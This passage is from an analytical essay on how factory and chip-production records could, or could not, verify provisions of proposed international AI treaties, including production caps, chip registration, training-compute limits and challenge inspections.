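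The cap also depends on what counts as an AI chip. In their notes on definitions, Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, yet in their notes on production they say AI chips are easy to recognize by their large memory and specialized circuits. Both statements can be true of today's products, but a company facing a cap would have a reason to design chips that fall just outside the definition. Inspectors should therefore also count large chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

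All of this assumes that inspectors can enter the factories. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and many governments do not recognize it as a state, so it might be unable to sign. Scher and colleagues point to a model in Taiwan's nuclear inspections, which the IAEA carries out under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

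Inspectors would also need more access inside plants than some earlier treaties gave them. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants for 13 years and could weigh vehicles that left. A missile is large enough to detect that way, but a truck can carry thousands of chips, and inspectors can't tell what the chips do from outside the crate.

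### Required features on new chips

Some proposals would require new chips to have built-in safeguards. In one option that Scher and colleagues discuss, every new AI chip would have a lock that disabled it unless several governments kept approving it. If a country left the treaty, the others could withhold approval.

Factory records could show whether a chip has the lock. The foundry has the design, and inspectors could cut open a sample of dies to check that they match it. Wasil and colleagues list such checks as one purpose of inspecting chip plants. If inspectors sampled the dies before shipment, they would find a missing lock before anyone could use the chips.

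It is harder to establish whether the lock works. The owner might replace its control software, or the designer might have left a hidden way around the lock. To find out, specialists would have to try to defeat the lock on finished chips in a laboratory, and repeat the tests after software updates. Production data therefore support a rule that chips must contain a feature, but only partly support a rule that the feature must work.

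### Sales to countries outside the treaty

Both drafts would let members sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to each other but generally not to outsiders. Factory records could show how many chips left the packaging plant and who received them first. To trace the chips further, inspectors would need sales, customs and shipping records, and they might not discover a breach for months. TSMC's order books correctly listed Sophgo as the customer, but the dies apparently ended up with Huawei.

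Wasil and colleagues suggest watching for a surge of chip imports that far exceeds what a region's declared data centers need. They go too far in saying that it would indicate non-compliance, because the importer might be filling a warehouse, replacing old chips, or planning a data center that it has not yet declared. A surge is a good reason to ask questions, and factory data would help by showing whether the supplier had made that many chips.

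Scher and colleagues would also restrict selling outsiders ordinary chips made with 28 nm or more advanced processes. Read literally, this restriction would cover the main processor in nearly every recent smartphone. No agency could track all of those processors from factory to buyer, so the treaty would need a narrower definition or an exemption for consumer goods.

The main text would still let outsiders rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues say members could ban such rentals if necessary. Factory records could not help enforce that ban, because the rented chips would not move.

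A treaty might instead reward members with chips. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify agreements to share AI chips today, provided the sender accepts the risk of misuse. Production records would help a recipient check that the chips were new and matched what the sender had promised. The sender would need other evidence of how the recipient used them.

### Declared stocks and registered data centers

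Members would have 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit, move it to a declared facility and submit a register. The register would list each chip's type, location and, where available, serial number, and members would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

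Production data are more useful here for new chips than for old ones. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to follow each new chip from the factory until someone installs it in a declared data center. With a list of IDs from the packaging plant, inspectors could check whether each chip appeared in the register. For older chips, such a list would show only that a chip once existed.

The 120-day deadline also conflicts with the timetable in the paper's appendix, where Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, down to 16 H100s, could take two years. A member acting in good faith might therefore have an incomplete register for about 20 months after the deadline, and a verifier who compared the register with factory data could mistake the delay for cheating.

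Scher and colleagues rate "supply chain tracking" as very useful for international verification at every size down to 16 H100s, but very useful for a country searching its own territory only above about 1,000 H100s. This difference is hard to explain, because the country's own police have fuller access to the records than foreign verifiers do. The ratings also cover more than production data, since they rely mainly on sales records from designers such as Nvidia and server makers such as Dell, which show where chips went after the factory.

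A chip count is far too imprecise to find groups of 16. The hypothetical country in the earlier chip balance had a combined error of about 305,000 chips, enough for 19,000 such groups. Identifying individual chips is more promising, because finding one serial number in the wrong place can reveal a breach however large the error in the total.

A cap on each country's total computing power, which Scher and colleagues do not propose, would face the same problems with old chips. Factory records would show the model and speed of each new chip, so a country could not report a powerful chip as a weak one. Inspectors would also need rental records from cloud companies and a rule for deciding which country's total includes rented chips.

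### Limits on training and pauses

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is too low for a chip count to enforce. Scher and colleagues assume that H100s run 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, which is about two and a half times as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization used for the 100-day runs above. At that speed, 32 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and no plausible count could show that a country had fewer than 32 unmonitored H100s.

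The lower limits are even harder to verify with production data. A group of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²³ in 73 days. A group of that size could legally stay outside a declared facility, so its owner could post-train a model downloaded before the treaty past the limit on unmonitored hardware. The threshold was set at 16 partly because smaller groups are harder to find and few individuals own that many chips. Treaty members would have to register smaller groups to close this gap, or accept that enforcing the post-training limit depends on whistleblowers and intelligence.

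Production data would be more useful if the ceiling were much higher. At the same speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 16,000 H100s for a year, and a count of chips might rule out such a run in a small country. But the drafts set their limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

Other proposals use the same kind of limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes banning AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" and regulating those above a "Danger Threshold." Despite the title, both thresholds apply to the computing power behind each system, not the world's total. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends its own treaty with a compute threshold. To enforce these limits, verifiers would need to know what the chips computed.

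To monitor how chips are used, the drafts rely on checks at data centers rather than at factories. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It would monitor declared data centers from inside, with methods such as inspectors, cameras, power measurements and re-running declared work. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were doing something forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off. Scher and colleagues also require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before a reportable run begins. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It is looser, treating 30 days without a response from the treaty agency as approval.

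Factory records would not show whether companies were complying with a pause in training. Orders could rise during a pause because companies were buying chips to serve users, and a company could break the pause while orders fell by training a model on chips it already had.

### Research, testing and deployment

Production data cannot support most rules on research, because a team can invent a better training method on a small cluster and that would not show up in the data. The drafts would instead rely on whistleblowers, auditors inside organizations and interviews with researchers.

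Production data could support rules about chips. Article VIII in *If Anyone Builds It* restricts research into better ways to make AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones. Engineers can design a chip entirely on computers, but they need masks and test wafers to find out whether it works. The foundry making the test wafers would receive the design and could report it, perhaps years after the work began but before anyone could produce the chip in quantity.

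Improvements to manufacturing are more ambiguous because a foundry may develop a new process for phone processors that also makes better AI chips. Records would show the improvement but not its purpose, so production data can help enforce these research rules but is not enough on its own.

Production data could not support treaty provisions on testing finished models or on how people use them. One cluster could run a carefully tested model while an identical cluster, built from the same batch of chips, runs an untested one.

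### The provisions compared

In the table, "supports" means factory records would supply most of the evidence, if inspectors had access to the relevant plants. "Assists" means the records would help only alongside stronger evidence from elsewhere.

| Provision | What production data show | What else verifiers need | When a breach would appear | How they could go wrong | Role of production data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
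| Limits on new factories | Machines ordered and delivered | Site visits, local toolmakers' records | Months or years before chips | Plant makes phone or car chips | Supports |
| Limits on equipment sales | Model, buyer and delivery date | Checks on parts and resale | At the next delivery report | Machine is idle or broken | Supports |
| Halt on AI chip production | Wafers or packages made after the halt | Search for hidden plants | Days or weeks at monitored plants | Company packages old dies | Supports |
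| Cap on AI chip production | Finished chips of each model | Checks on scrap and stock | Weeks if large, up to a year if small | Real drop in yield looks like theft | Supports |
| Required chip features | Whether the feature is present | Laboratory attacks, software checks | Before shipment if missing | Feature is present but disabled | Supports presence, assists on function |
| Ban on sales to non-parties | Chips shipped and first recipient | Sales, customs and end-user records | Often months later | Warehouse stock looks like diversion | Assists |
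| Declared national stocks | Chips made, by model | Old sales records, inspections | At the next declaration | Scrapped chips look hidden | Assists |
| Caps on national compute | Speed of new chips | Stock checks, rental records | Months | Wrong country gets the blame for rented chips | Assists |
| Registration in data centers | IDs of new chips | Checks of IDs on site | Up to 90 days | Small legal groups look like a secret cluster | Assists, strongest for new chips |
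| Limits on chip research | New designs and test wafers | Interviews, checks on design firms | Late, but before mass production | Phone technology looks like AI research | Assists |
| Limits on FLOP per run | Only a ceiling on total computing | Evidence from data centers | Not from factory data | Capacity looks like proof of use | None at the proposed limits |
| Pauses in training | Nothing about current use | Evidence from data centers | Not from factory data | New orders look like new training | None |
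| Rules on algorithms, testing or deployment | Nothing | Developer records, interviews, model tests | Not from factory data | Any inference would be a guess | None |

### What a report could claim

Suppose the treaty body compares factory records with members' registers for one chip model with the same computing power as an H100. Packaging plants have shipped 1,040,000 of the chips since the treaty began. Members have registered 1,000,000, and inspectors have confirmed another 15,000 in warehouses or in transit. That leaves 25,000 unaccounted for, and the records could be wrong by up to 8,000.

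A careful report would say that at least 17,000 more of these chips exist than members have declared or inspectors have found. If the designer's sales records showed that most of the unaccounted-for chips went to a distributor in one country, the report could give the distributor's name and the dates. It could also say that 17,000 such chips, working together, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours.

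If fewer chips were registered than produced, the shortfall would not show that anyone had trained a forbidden model, because the missing chips might be unused. It would not show that a member had broken the registration rules either, because under both drafts the chips could legally be kept unregistered in about 1,100 separate groups of 16. Scher and colleagues considered requiring owners to register every chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few chips to be left once members have registered their clusters. If negotiators want to use production data as evidence, requiring registration of all new chips would make a shortfall much more informative.

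The wording matters because the penalties can be severe. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities if they had credible evidence of a violation aimed at building superintelligence. A shortfall in a chip balance should never meet that standard by itself. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, UN inspectors could not account for some of the country's chemical and biological material, and American and British officials treated this as a sign of hidden weapons. Investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles.

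### From a shortfall to an inspection

A shortfall can still justify asking for an inspection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. A member raises its concern with the country involved, the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days.
2. The country might produce the chips, show that inspectors certified their destruction, or point to a clerical error.
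3. If the explanation fails, the member can ask the council for a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site.
4. If the council agrees, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until then, other members may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.
5. Inspectors count the chips they find and could compare their IDs with factory records.

Production data are most useful in the first two steps, because they give the accused country a specific number to explain. They are least useful in the third, where the member has to name a site. Delivery records might lead verifiers to a distributor's warehouse, but to trace the chips further they would need a tip from an employee, evidence of unusual power use, or satellite images.

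The draft requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" for a challenge inspection. Its definition of those activities includes steps toward a violation, such as hiding a cluster, so a large unexplained shortfall plus a plausible location should qualify. A shortfall without a location would justify more questions and perhaps a check of the distributor's books. Members can face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, so the council could not search every possible building.

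Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the council could not approve a challenge inspection without both the United States and China, so either could block one on its own territory. *If Anyone Builds It* would require only a majority of its 15-member council. That makes factory evidence more likely to lead to action, but a great power might refuse to join on those terms. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for the veto by giving both countries all the information that the technical body collects, so each could draw its own conclusions even if the other blocked an inspection.

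North Korea offers a precedent. In 1992, the IAEA's laboratory tests indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, though they did not show that it had built a bomb. American satellite images pointed to two suspicious sites, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The discrepancy had identified a real problem and justified the request, but it could not force the government to accept an inspection.

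An inspection prompted by a shortfall is more likely to find hidden hardware than to stop a run in progress, because clarification and access could take six days even if the council decided at once. About 2,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The register is updated quarterly, and 1,000 H100s could complete seven such runs between updates.

### How early the warning would come

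Wasil and colleagues say verification should ideally give warnings that are both early and reliable. A warning is early if it comes before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation is very likely to trigger it. Production data provide warnings at several times, and the earliest are the least specific.

A government that wanted a secret chip supply would first need a new factory, and would have to order lithography machines, build clean rooms and train staff years before it had many chips. TSMC, for example, began building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Satellite images could show the factory, and equipment makers would know about the orders. But the same evidence would fit a plant for phone processors, so an observer could conclude only that the country was gaining the ability to make advanced chips.

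Wafers come much later and give a clearer signal, if inspectors know the design. Memory and packaging give an even more specific one. Epoch AI assumes lags of eight to ten weeks between these stages and a chip's sale, so inspectors at a monitored plant might have two months or more to find out who ordered an unexpected batch.

These warnings work best against a country that needs new chips, because factory data would give no warning about one that already has enough. If a country had a million registered H100s, expelled the inspectors and used all the chips together, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about six days, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. With half as many chips, it would need about 12 days. An annual limit on production would change these times only slowly, because the existing chips would remain.

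Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, leaving others plenty of time to respond. They still chose to keep the chips because of their peaceful uses, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter a sudden violation.

They also recommend that governments start tracking chips and production now, before any treaty exists. Governments would first make limited declarations about AI hardware. The United States and China would then confidentially exchange data center locations and capacity each year. Production data could be used to test the declarations. This might make it easy to catch a country that understated its stock by half, but not one that left out a few thousand chips. The exchanges would give both governments time to agree on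 how to count before a disputed number could lead to sanctions.
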